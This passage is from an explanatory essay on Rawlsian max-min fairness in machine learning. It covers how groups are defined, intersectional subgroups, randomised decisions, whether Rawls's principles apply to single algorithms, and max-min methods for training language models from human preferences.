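Model 1 comes last when the groups are separate and first when A and C are merged, although nobody's predictions have changed. Merging C with the much larger group A hides C's low accuracy in A's high average. If all three groups are merged, only one group remains, so maximin becomes maximising average accuracy.

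According to Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, Rawls intended the least advantaged group to include more than the very worst-off individuals, and he gave priority to the group's total or average benefit. He therefore needs to say where the group ends, and can't avoid this problem by considering only the very worst-off.

The objection shows that maximin needs an argument for a particular list of groups, not that every list is equally good. Merging A and C would need a reason, such as evidence that they have the same needs, and the gap in their accuracy under Model 1 is evidence that they don't. Merging groups cannot lower the reported accuracy of the worst-served group, so a developer who wants a good score has a motive to merge. One safeguard is to settle the list of groups before seeing any results.

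### Intersecting groups

Dividing people by one attribute at a time can hide poor performance for a group defined by a combination of attributes. In this invented example, the four groups in the body of the table are equal in size.

| Accuracy (%) | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 75 | 95 | 85 |
| White users | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| All | 85 | 85 | 85 |

A developer who checks race and sex separately finds 85% for each race and each sex, and misses the 75% for Black women and white men. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba et al., 2026) cites a study of commercial image classifiers in which the disparities for combinations of sex and skin tone were larger than the disparities for sex and for skin tone added together.

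Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a data set of 10,000 people averages fewer than ten per combination. Němeček and colleagues instead search for the combination that a model treats most unequally, add a constraint to protect it, retrain the model and search again. They often needed fewer than ten constraints.

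They present this as a way to help the most disadvantaged, in the spirit of Rawls, but their measure does something different. For a subgroup $S$, one version requires

$$P(S) \times \big|\,P(\text{positive decision}) - P(\text{positive decision} \mid S)\,\big| \le \gamma,$$

where $P(S)$ is the subgroup's share of the population. The gap counts equally in both directions, so the "most unfair" subgroup may be one that receives too many positive decisions. Multiplying by the subgroup's share also makes the limit looser for small groups. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a subgroup with half the population can be at most 2 percentage points from the average, while a subgroup with 2% of the population can be 50 points away.

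*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* finds that apparent fairness violations in small intersecting groups are often noise. Maximin is especially vulnerable to this noise because it selects the lowest of many uncertain estimates. If a model is 85% accurate for each of 100 groups and the developer tests it on 50 people from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 71% on average. The thesis proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of each group and identifies groups too small for any conclusion. A developer can't assume that such a group is well served, and can only find out by collecting more data about it.

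### Fair chances for individuals

A developer can miss badly served people no matter how many attributes it checks, because those people may have no recorded attribute in common. Some methods look for people with high losses instead, but they can mistake outliers for a group. Dividing people into ever smaller groups eventually means applying maximin to each person.

For a single right-or-wrong prediction, this rule can't rank ordinary models. Each person's utility is 1 or 0, so every model that makes at least one mistake has the same minimum, zero. Choosing a model at random avoids the tie. If the developer uses model $t$ with probability $p_t$, and $a_{it}$ is 1 when that model is right about person $i$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

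$$\max_{p} \; \min_{i} \; \sum_t p_t\, a_{it}.$$

If there are four people and four models, and each model is wrong about a different person, then using any one model guarantees a wrong prediction for one person. Choosing among the four uniformly at random gives everyone a 75% chance of a correct prediction, and the expected number of mistakes is still one.

Maximin reduces overall accuracy much more when helping one person means failing many others. In the most extreme form of this objection from numbers, one model is right about 99 people out of 100 and the only alternative is right about just the remaining person. Maximin requires the developer to use each model half the time. Everyone then has a 50% chance of a correct prediction, and the expected number of correct predictions falls from 99 to 50.

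The rule also requires information that developers rarely have. They can tell which predictions are right only for people whose outcomes they know. For anyone new, they have to use data on people with similar inputs to estimate the chance that a prediction is correct, which means relying on groups again.

Randomising is more practical for sharing out a scarce good. If five equally qualified people apply for three interviews, a lottery gives each a 60% chance, while a fixed ranking guarantees interviews to three and excludes the other two. In the German credit example, Gupta and colleagues found that random lending rules made applicants' utilities more equal across groups for the same lender utility. They compared these rules only with ones that approve everyone above a cutoff, so the result doesn't contradict Wilms and Heitz's proof, which also allows rules that approve the people below a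 cutoff.

An equal chance in a random draw is worth more when the draw is repeated. Someone who uses a service every day, with a new draw each time, will get close to the average result over a year. But someone who applies for one mortgage gets only one draw, and if they lose, they go without the mortgage even though they had the same chance as everyone else.

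## Whether Rawls's principle applies to a single algorithm

Rawls's difference principle concerns how people fare over a whole life, under all of a society's main institutions taken together. A model can give someone a wrong answer without making them badly off in this sense. Critics therefore object that the principle has no direct bearing on the error rates of one product, and that Rawls's argument does not support max-min fairness in machine learning, even though it is named after him.

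### The basic-structure objection

To apply the difference principle to a model, a developer has to substitute one program for a society's institutions, accuracy for income and other primary goods, and groups defined by race, sex or accent for economic classes. These substitutions can reverse which group has priority. Suppose a speech recogniser works worst for people with a certain accent, one of whom is a rich banker, and works well for a group that includes a cleaner on the minimum wage. The banker's group has priority under max-min fairness, whereas the cleaner's economic class has priority under the difference principle.

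*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers who appeal to principles for the basic structure have not grounded their concerns in principles that govern individual actions. The paper also notes that other philosophers criticised Rawls's narrow focus. Susan Moller Okin thought it led him to overlook injustice to women within the family, and G. A. Cohen thought it left too much room for self-interest. Anyone who agrees with Cohen has a reason to apply egalitarian principles to everyday choices, including a developer's, but doing so revises Rawls's theory.

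An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, uses Rawls's focus on the basic structure of society to argue that some unfairness may always remain in algorithms. That focus alone supports a weaker conclusion, because an algorithm can't violate a principle that doesn't apply to it.

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, argues that Rawls had no theory of single injustices, such as a hiring tool that marks women down. Rawls's *ideal theory* describes a fully just society, and his *nonideal theory* covers how to reach it through steps that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed. On this reading, a society may leave a particular injustice in place if removing it would make the just society harder to reach.

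Silva prefers the work of the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who studied how social structures give some groups power over others. Silva's example is a teacher who seats brown-eyed children in a back corner. The teacher gets used to not looking there and eventually never notices when a bright brown-eyed girl raises her hand. Silva compares the girl to the women whose applications an Amazon hiring tool screened out.

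This is a good reason to look at more than error rates, but Silva underestimates what Rawls offers. An employer whose tool rejects qualified women denies them fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls ranks above the difference principle. Silva also objects that "the worst-off" means people with the least income or wealth, not a race or a sex. This objection is aimed at Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard, who criticise Rawlsian fairness in AI but still assume that its groups can be races or sexes. Silva is right about the usual case, but in *A Theory of Justice* Rawls allows sex, race or culture to define a relevant position in a society that assigns unequal basic rights on those grounds.

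The original position also fits a single model poorly. Rawls's parties make one irrevocable choice about their whole lives, whereas a developer can replace a bad model and a user can ignore a bad film recommendation. A recommender that avoided every risk of a bad suggestion would offer people only what they already know they like.

Applying maximin to the results of single decisions can also rule out useful services. Suppose everyone pays an insurer $50 to cover a possible loss of $1,000, and the insurer's model wrongly rejects a few valid claims. Those customers end up $1,050 poorer, whereas they would have lost $1,000 without insurance. If they count as the worst-off group, maximin forbids the insurance, even though every customer had a good reason to buy it. Rawls avoids this result because he compares the prospects of people in different social positions, not the outcomes of individual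 decisions.

### Algorithms inside major institutions

Some algorithms may belong to the basic structure. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that a society's institutions consist of people and technology working together, so a court that relies on a risk score to decide who gets bail consists partly of software. Rawls gave two reasons for applying principles of justice to an institution, and Gabriel thinks both now apply to some AI systems.

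One reason is *background justice*. Many separate transactions can add up to inequalities so large that poor people have to accept whatever terms the powerful offer them. Institutions such as taxation counteract this, and algorithms increasingly help decide who gets credit, insurance and welfare. The other reason is that institutions profoundly affect people's lives. AI systems can affect whether someone keeps a food subsidy, finds housing or attracts police attention.

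Gabriel is less sure about search engines and recommender systems. They may shape what people believe and want, but it is unclear whether background justice depends on them. They can still be subject to requirements of justice. For example, Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought they must leave citizens a fair chance to influence politics.

Under Gabriel's standard, a system inside the basic structure has to make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design could, not just better off than they are today. A government can't rely only on redistributing money afterwards, because this may not repair the damage to people's self-respect. Developers should also test these systems before release and explain their performance in non-technical terms, and a company can't justify them to the public by its private goals alone.

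Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measured gains from an equal division, not from an unjust status quo. A bank therefore can't satisfy Rawls's principle just by showing that its new model leaves no group worse off than its old one did.

Gabriel's argument gives the designers of a bail or welfare system a strong reason to ask how the system affects the worst-off. The argument gives less support to max-min error rates. Gabriel asks about the least advantaged member "of that system", while the difference principle concerns the least advantaged members of society. In a welfare system these are probably the same people, but in a system that approves business loans, nearly every applicant may be better off than the poorest citizens, who never apply.

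Rawls's followers have a similar dispute about private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for injuries. According to the philosopher Samuel Freeman, David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana think Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should determine all of private law and guide its interpretation. Freeman's own view differs only modestly. But applying the difference principle to contract law need not require every seller to charge whatever price most helps the poorest buyers. By analogy, the principle could govern the rules for lending models, such as a legal minimum accuracy for every group, without governing each lender's choice of model.

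Buijsman accepts that Rawls did not intend his account for every algorithmic decision, but argues that it should also apply on a smaller scale because companies shape society so much. This is plausible for a company that handles most of a country's mortgages, but less so for one of fifty competing lenders.

### MinMax fairness as a solution to bias

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, defend a more direct step from Rawls to a single model. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, all open to reasonable objections. Barsotti and Koçer compare this with the state of political philosophy before Rawls, and they propose Rawls's solution. People behind a veil of ignorance don't know which disadvantages they will have, so they would try to limit the worst result. This could also protect people with unrecorded disadvantages, such as a disability.

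The argument depends on the maximin rule, so Harsanyi's objection applies to it. A typical loan decision also does not meet the special conditions under which Rawls defended that rule. The paper's definition of fairness differs from maximin as well. Taken literally, it requires parity, since a model is fair only if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. If we count all errors as systematic, only Model 3 of the five invented models meets this standard, even though Model 2 dominates Model 3.

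Barsotti and Koçer illustrate a just inequality with high pay for surgeons. If everyone has access to health care, this pay can help poorer patients by giving surgeons time to rest and improve their skills. By contrast, group A's 88% accuracy under Model 2 does nothing for group C. The developer accepts that inequality only because removing it would not help C either.

Companies sometimes say that serving one group first will eventually help everyone. A developer might release a voice assistant for young people in large cities, who adopt new products quickly, and promise that their feedback and money will help it build versions that suit everyone else. The difference principle permits this if the promise is true. But other groups speak differently and may bring in less money, so the later versions may be poor or never appear. Meanwhile, most of the feedback comes from people the product already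 serves well. A company that defends such a release on Rawlsian grounds needs evidence that the worst-served groups will gain.

### When every model maximises its own minimum

Even if the difference principle applies to the algorithms in the basic structure as a group, it may not apply to each one individually. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that the principle can hold in each separate decision and still fail for society as a whole.

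Suppose one system decides on loans and another on job applications, and both affect the same two groups. Each system's developer can choose between two models. The invented figures show the average benefit to a member of each group, in a unit that lets us add loan and job benefits together.

| | Group A | Group B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loan model 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
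| Job model 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Job model 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Under maximin, both developers choose their first model, and each group gets a total of 8. If both had chosen their second model, each group would have got 12. Choosing the model that looks fairer in each separate case therefore leaves both groups worse off.

In symbols, if $h_k$ is the model chosen for system $k$, then

$$\min_s \sum_k U_s(h_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k \min_s U_s(h_k).$$

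Applying maximin to each system separately makes the right-hand side as large as possible, which guarantees each group at least 8. The difference principle concerns the left-hand side, which can be much larger when a group that loses in one system gains in another.

If the same group is worst-off in every system, whichever models the developers choose, then separate maximin choices give the best overall result. That group's total is the sum of the minimums, so raising each minimum as far as possible also maximizes the total. The counterexample works only because loan model 2 is worse for A and job model 2 is worse for B. Separate maximin choices are therefore a better guide in a society where the same people are worst-off everywhere, which is the situation many fairness researchers fear.

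People's starting positions also matter. Suppose members of group A begin with 10 more units than members of B, from inherited wealth. The best combination for the worst-off is then loan model 2 with job model 1, which leaves A with 17 and B with 13. A loan developer who looks only at the loan figures rejects loan model 2, which leaves A with one more unit and B, the much poorer group, with five fewer.

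No developer could do this calculation in practice, because it requires a common measure of benefit and knowledge of every other system. It may also be wrong to add up the benefits from different systems, because one system can affect another's results. If employers check credit records, for example, a lending model's mistake can also leave someone without a job. The problem is smaller for systems that affect more of people's lives. A government program that set every household's taxes and benefits would come close to the kind of scheme Rawls had in mind, although its results would still depend on wages, rents and other algorithms.

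*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality. That is plausible for income inequality, but money can't replace an early diagnosis that a model missed, so we would still need models that work for everyone.

### Liberty and opportunity come first

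If the difference principle did apply to a hiring model, the model would still have to satisfy the principles that Rawls ranks higher. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a large employer, and 50 in each group are qualified.

| | Accuracy in each group | Qualified people accepted, group A | Qualified people accepted, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
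| Model Y | 78% | 39 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

Model X's only mistakes are accepting unqualified people in group A and rejecting qualified people in group B. Maximin over accuracy selects this model. But it violates fair equality of opportunity, because a qualified applicant from A is certain to get a job while one from B has only a 60% chance. Neither the higher minimum accuracy nor a rise in the incomes of the poorest could justify this discrimination.

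Rawls permits unequal opportunities if they improve the opportunities of those who have less. This is close to a maximin rule for opportunities, and it selects Model Y because 78% of B's qualified applicants get a job instead of 60%. An employer who wants to follow Rawls therefore has to measure each group's opportunities, here the share of its qualified applicants who get a job, and maximise the lowest.

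A system can also meet a statistical standard of fairness and still violate basic rights, as *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out. For example, a government might use face recognition to identify peaceful protesters. Making the system more accurate for the ethnic group it recognises worst would only put more people at risk. Gabriel suggests that Rawls's list of basic liberties may now need to include protection from invasive surveillance.

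Gabriel also argues that equal liberty forbids some kinds of algorithmic discrimination. The principle already forbids public institutions from applying their rules unevenly because of officials' prejudice, and he sees no reason to excuse the same bias in software. Equal liberty is therefore often the relevant Rawlsian principle for police and courts. It gives a government less freedom than maximin does to accept a higher rate of wrongful arrests for one group.

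A good hiring model is not enough for fair equality of opportunity, because an employer sees applicants only after unequal schooling has affected their qualifications. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* therefore considers using some competitions to give people from disadvantaged groups a chance to develop their qualifications, as a training scheme might. Gabriel likewise thinks AI systems should help counteract bias in society, but warns that giving groups similar outcomes may conflict with treating individuals consistently.

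### Rawls read as a theory of equal opportunity

Some machine learning work that uses Rawls's name does not rely on the difference principle. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, start from fair equality of opportunity. In their example, each day a bank receives one loan application from each of $k$ groups and grants one loan. The relationship between an applicant's record and their quality, such as their chance of repaying, can differ between groups. For instance, a college degree may predict repayment less well in a group whose members grew up with little money.

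The bank must never favour a worse applicant over a better one. If $f_i(x_i)$ is the quality of the applicant from group $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the bank chooses that applicant, the rule is

$$f_i(x_i) > f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_i \ge \pi_j.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this must hold for every pair of applicants on every day, including while the bank is still learning.

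A bank that knew every applicant's quality could follow the rule by choosing the best one, so fairness would not reduce its profits. But it has to learn from the loans it makes, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ordinary learning algorithms sometimes choose applicants from a group they have little data on to learn more about that group, which can be unfair to a better applicant.

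The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues tested avoids this by choosing at random among applicants it can't yet rank. Suppose it estimates that the quality of four applicants is between 60 and 80, 53 and 63, 46 and 54, and 30 and 40. The first range overlaps with the second, and the second with the third, so those three applicants get an equal chance and the fourth gets none. The first applicant is almost certainly better than the third, but giving the first a higher chance would mean favouring the first over the second or the second over the third, and either could be a mistake.

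As data accumulate, the ranges shrink and the choices approach those of a bank that knows everyone's quality. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair algorithm can learn at a rate within a factor of $k\sqrt{d}$ of the best unrestricted algorithms, where $k$ is the number of groups and $d$ is the number of facts recorded about each applicant. With 4 groups and 25 facts, that factor is 20.

Joseph and colleagues' rule and maximin can require opposite decisions. Suppose an applicant from a poor group has a 70% chance of repaying and an applicant from a richer group has an 80% chance. A lender that gives priority to the poor group may choose the first applicant, but the rule forbids the lender to favour her. The rule also ignores why her chance is lower. If it is lower because she grew up poor, then under Rawls's principle of fair opportunity, society should do something about that, whereas the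 rule takes her present record as given. Later versions of the paper do not mention Rawls.

*RAWLSNET* (2021) modifies a statistical model to represent fair equality of opportunity. It lists several other works that use this principle to justify particular fairness measures, including parity measures. A method called "Rawlsian" may therefore raise the lowest accuracy, equalise rates between groups or rank individuals by merit.

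### Max-min fairness without Rawls

A developer can use max-min fairness without claiming that Rawls's theory requires it. Rawls used the term *local justice* for the principles that apply inside associations such as firms and universities, and held that principles for the basic structure limit these principles but do not determine them. So a hospital could adopt maximin for its diagnostic models, as it might adopt a rule for allocating beds, provided that it respects people's liberties and opportunities.

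The hospital would then need its own argument for the rule. It would have to explain why its patients have equal claims on the hospital, why accuracy measures what they are owed, and why the worst-served group's claim takes priority over larger gains to others.

Equal claims are easiest to defend in a public service. Citizens fund a national health service through their taxes and have the same right to treatment, so a group that its models serve badly can ask why it gets less. This is reciprocity on a smaller scale than Rawls had in mind. A company that sells a voice assistant mainly owes its customers what it promised them. If it advertises that the product works for everyone, people whose accents the product can't recognize have a fair complaint. But the complaint gives them no priority once the product works adequately for them, so the promise supports a minimum standard rather than maximin.

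Uncertainty about who will use a model is another reason for caution, though it weakens as the developer learns who the users are. Absolute priority for the worst-served is harder to justify without Rawls, whose reasons for it depend partly on people being unable to easily leave the basic structure of society. A patient who can reach only one hospital is in a partly similar position, unlike someone who can switch to another translation app. The case for giving priority to those a system serves worst is stronger when people depend on the system more and have fewer alternatives.

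## Max-min fairness for language models

People often disagree about what makes a chatbot's answer good. For example, one patient wants a brief explanation of a test result while another wants a detailed one, and neither is mistaken. Developers therefore train language models partly on people's preferences. To apply max-min fairness, a developer has to work out whose preferences the model satisfies least, which is harder than comparing error rates.

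### How people's choices train a model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text, and it has three steps:

- Developers train the model to imitate good example answers. The result is the *reference model*.
- People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices.
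- The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that is 1 point ahead has a 73% chance, and one that is 3 points ahead has a 95% chance.

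The last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the distance between the new model and the reference model. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

### Why a single reward favours the larger group

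Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from group A, whose members choose a detailed answer over a brief one 90% of the time. The other 20% come from group B, whose members choose the brief answer 90% of the time. The detailed answer wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores it about 1.05 points higher than the brief one. A reward model trained on group B alone would score the brief answer 2.2 points higher.

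The last step widens the imbalance. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the trained model gives the detailed answer 99.5% of the time, even though a fifth of the comparisons favoured the brief one.

With more than two answers, a single reward doesn't always follow the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the reward ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers as detailed, medium, brief, and 40% rank them as medium, brief, detailed. The medium answer beats the detailed one 40% of the time and the brief one every time, so it scores 70%. The detailed answer scores only 60%, so the medium answer gets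 the higher reward even though most people prefer the detailed one.

Many developers first replace each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice. The resulting reward ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, and the detailed answer comes first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons applies a voting rule, which the developer may not have chosen deliberately, rather than revealing a neutral "human preference".

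A group can also be served poorly without being outnumbered. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three equal groups. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 56.2% accuracy and the others' with 41.2% and 40.3%. Using a separate reward model for each group raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. The study is small, but it suggests that conflicting preferences alone can make a reward model serve a group poorly.

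### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to this problem. They first prove a limit on what a single reward can achieve. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the comparisons. The *alignment gap* is how much lower the group's regularised reward (average reward minus the penalty) is under the shared model than under a model trained only for that group. Their theorem states that

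$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{D^2},$$

where $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ depend on how the models represent answers. The term $\varepsilon$, which must be positive, measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups it is the distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the example above. The bound is then four times as high for group B as for group A, because $1-\eta_u$ is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. The outline of the proof squares the difference between the rewards, so $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should probably be squared as well. That would make the bound smaller but still above zero.

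The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result shows that a model trained on a single reward can't be ideal for a group with unusual preferences. But no shared model can be ideal for two groups that want different things, however the developer combines their rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that max-min training removes this shortfall.

Their method first learns a separate reward for each group, without needing group labels. It starts with several reward models and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

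- Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
- Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

The developer has to decide the number of groups in advance and needs to know which choices came from the same person. The language model $\pi$ is then trained to achieve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

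where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the distance from the reference model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it. This resembles the earlier game between a learner and a regulator, with all the weight on one group at a time.

In a first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority, 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. The conflict was mild because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone.

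The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. The table shows the results for one pair of groups. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group (%) | Reward accuracy, smaller group (%) | Win rate, larger group (%) | Win rate, smaller group (%) |
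|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

Compared with the single reward at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 15 points here and by 10 to 11 points for two other pairs of groups. The larger group did slightly better too. However, the separate rewards came from a data set with equal numbers of people in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward at 1:1. Compared with that, the lower of the two groups' win rates was 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points higher with MaxMin-RLHF for the three pairs. With only 50 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

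### When the worst-off group is also small

A group's reward has to be accurate before a developer can usefully maximise it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. The minority needed about 20% of the data, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used, to come close to parity with the majority.

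MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons, so the bound on its error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of their number. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Groups often have some preferences in common, so SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn a few shared traits, such as correctness or brevity, and then learns how much weight each group gives to each trait.

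Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for this method that depends only on the total number of comparisons. The bound can't be right as stated, because it would cover even a group that supplied no comparisons, and a group's weights still have to come from its own choices. The experiments are better evidence. The table gives the minority's average score, from 0 to 1, for film reviews and for worked answers to school mathematics problems.

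| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of max-min training with the true rewards, which scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF did better than the other method on reviews at every minority share of the data tested, but on mathematics only when that share was 10% or less. In both tasks the researchers gave the two groups a shared preference, which suits SharedRep-RLHF.

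### Serving the lowest group at every step

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three rules for combining groups' reward scores in a *federated* system, where each group keeps its own preference data and sends only these scores to a central server. The language model predicted answers to opinion surveys, and each group scored the predictions by how closely they matched its own estimated opinions. One rule averaged the groups' scores and another used only the lowest.

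The third rule, APPA, keeps a running average of each group's scores and gives more weight to groups with lower averages, without ignoring the others. If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. Once the scores are nearly equal, the rule switches to a plain average.

The table shows results for an international survey in which the groups were countries. The first number in each cell is the average score across countries, and the second is the lowest score for any country.

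| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.726 / 0.706 |
| Lowest group only | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.810 / 0.786 |
| Adaptive | 0.861 / 0.843 | 0.848 / 0.834 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

On an index where 1 means identical scores for every group, the lowest-group and adaptive rules both exceeded 0.999, while averaging reached about 0.97. However, the lowest-group rule generally produced lower scores than the adaptive rule, even for the lowest group. There were exceptions in a US survey when the models ranked the possible answers. There, the lowest-group rule did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served group with Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230).

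These results count against a training method rather than against maximin as a goal. If a method maximised the lowest group score, no other method could achieve a higher one. Srewa and colleagues argue that using only one group's reward at each step discards useful information from the others. A developer who accepts maximin may therefore get closer to it with an algorithm that uses more than one group's reward at each step.

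### Rewards without a common scale

The survey scores all run from 0 to 1, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards. If a developer adds 10 to every reward for one group, the model predicts the same choices.

Maximin, however, depends on reward levels. Suppose answer X has a reward of 2 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, while answer Y has a reward of 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. Ignoring the penalty, the max-min model gives X a third of the time, and both groups average a reward of 0.67. Adding 2 to both of group 2's rewards doesn't change anyone's choices, but the max-min model then always gives X, so group 2 never gets the answer it prefers.

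The size of a reward point is also uncertain. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns larger reward differences to people who choose more consistently. But someone can care a great deal about a medical answer and still choose inconsistently because two versions are hard to compare. Disagreement within a group also shrinks the differences, even if each member has strong preferences.

Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal model spreads its probability most widely over different answers. This can't hold for every set of rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal model.

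"Worst-off" therefore has no definite meaning here until the developer adds an assumption. The developer can set each group's zero at its average reward under the reference model, so that maximin compares gains from training. This removes the arbitrary constant, but a point of reward may still not be worth the same to each group. The relative improvement measure of Han and colleagues addresses both problems by dividing each group's gain by its largest possible gain. If the reference model gives X and Y equally often, applying maximin to this measure keeps that even split, whatever constants we add to the groups' rewards. However, the measure treats each group's largest possible gain as equally important, which may be false.

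One can also ask people for ratings on a common scale, or compare win rates against the same model. Both methods put every group's scores in the same range, but a score of 0.7 may still mean something different to each group.

### A guarantee for each group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's average utility under the model with what the group would get from its own best fixed mix of answers, rather than ranking the groups against each other. A group's *distortion* is its average utility from that best mix divided by its average utility under the model. A distortion of 1 means the two are equal, and 2 means the group gets half as much from the model as from its best mix.

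Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person and can give different answers to different groups, which may overlap. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same level of consistency, $\kappa$. The chance of choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ is then the formula's value for a reward difference of $\kappa(U(a) - U(b))$. As the number of comparisons grows, the bound on every group's distortion approaches

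$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\kappa} + 1}{e^{\kappa} - 1}.$$

This is about 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.07 for $\kappa = 4$ and 5 for $\kappa = 10$. The guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent, because a person who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is.

In an example adapted from the proof, 17% of users get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from any other answer. The remaining 83% get 0 from X and 0.1 from any other answer. With $\kappa = 4$, X wins almost exactly half its comparisons with each alternative, so all the answers look equally good in the data. Yet X gives an average utility of 0.17, about twice as much as any other answer. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm limited to one comparison per person can guarantee a better factor if the available information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

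The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. If they share a favourite answer and the limit on distance from the reference model allows the model to give it every time, their distortion approaches 1. Small groups still require a lot of data. Reaching the same precision for a group with 1% of the users as for one with 10% takes ten times as many people in the whole data set.

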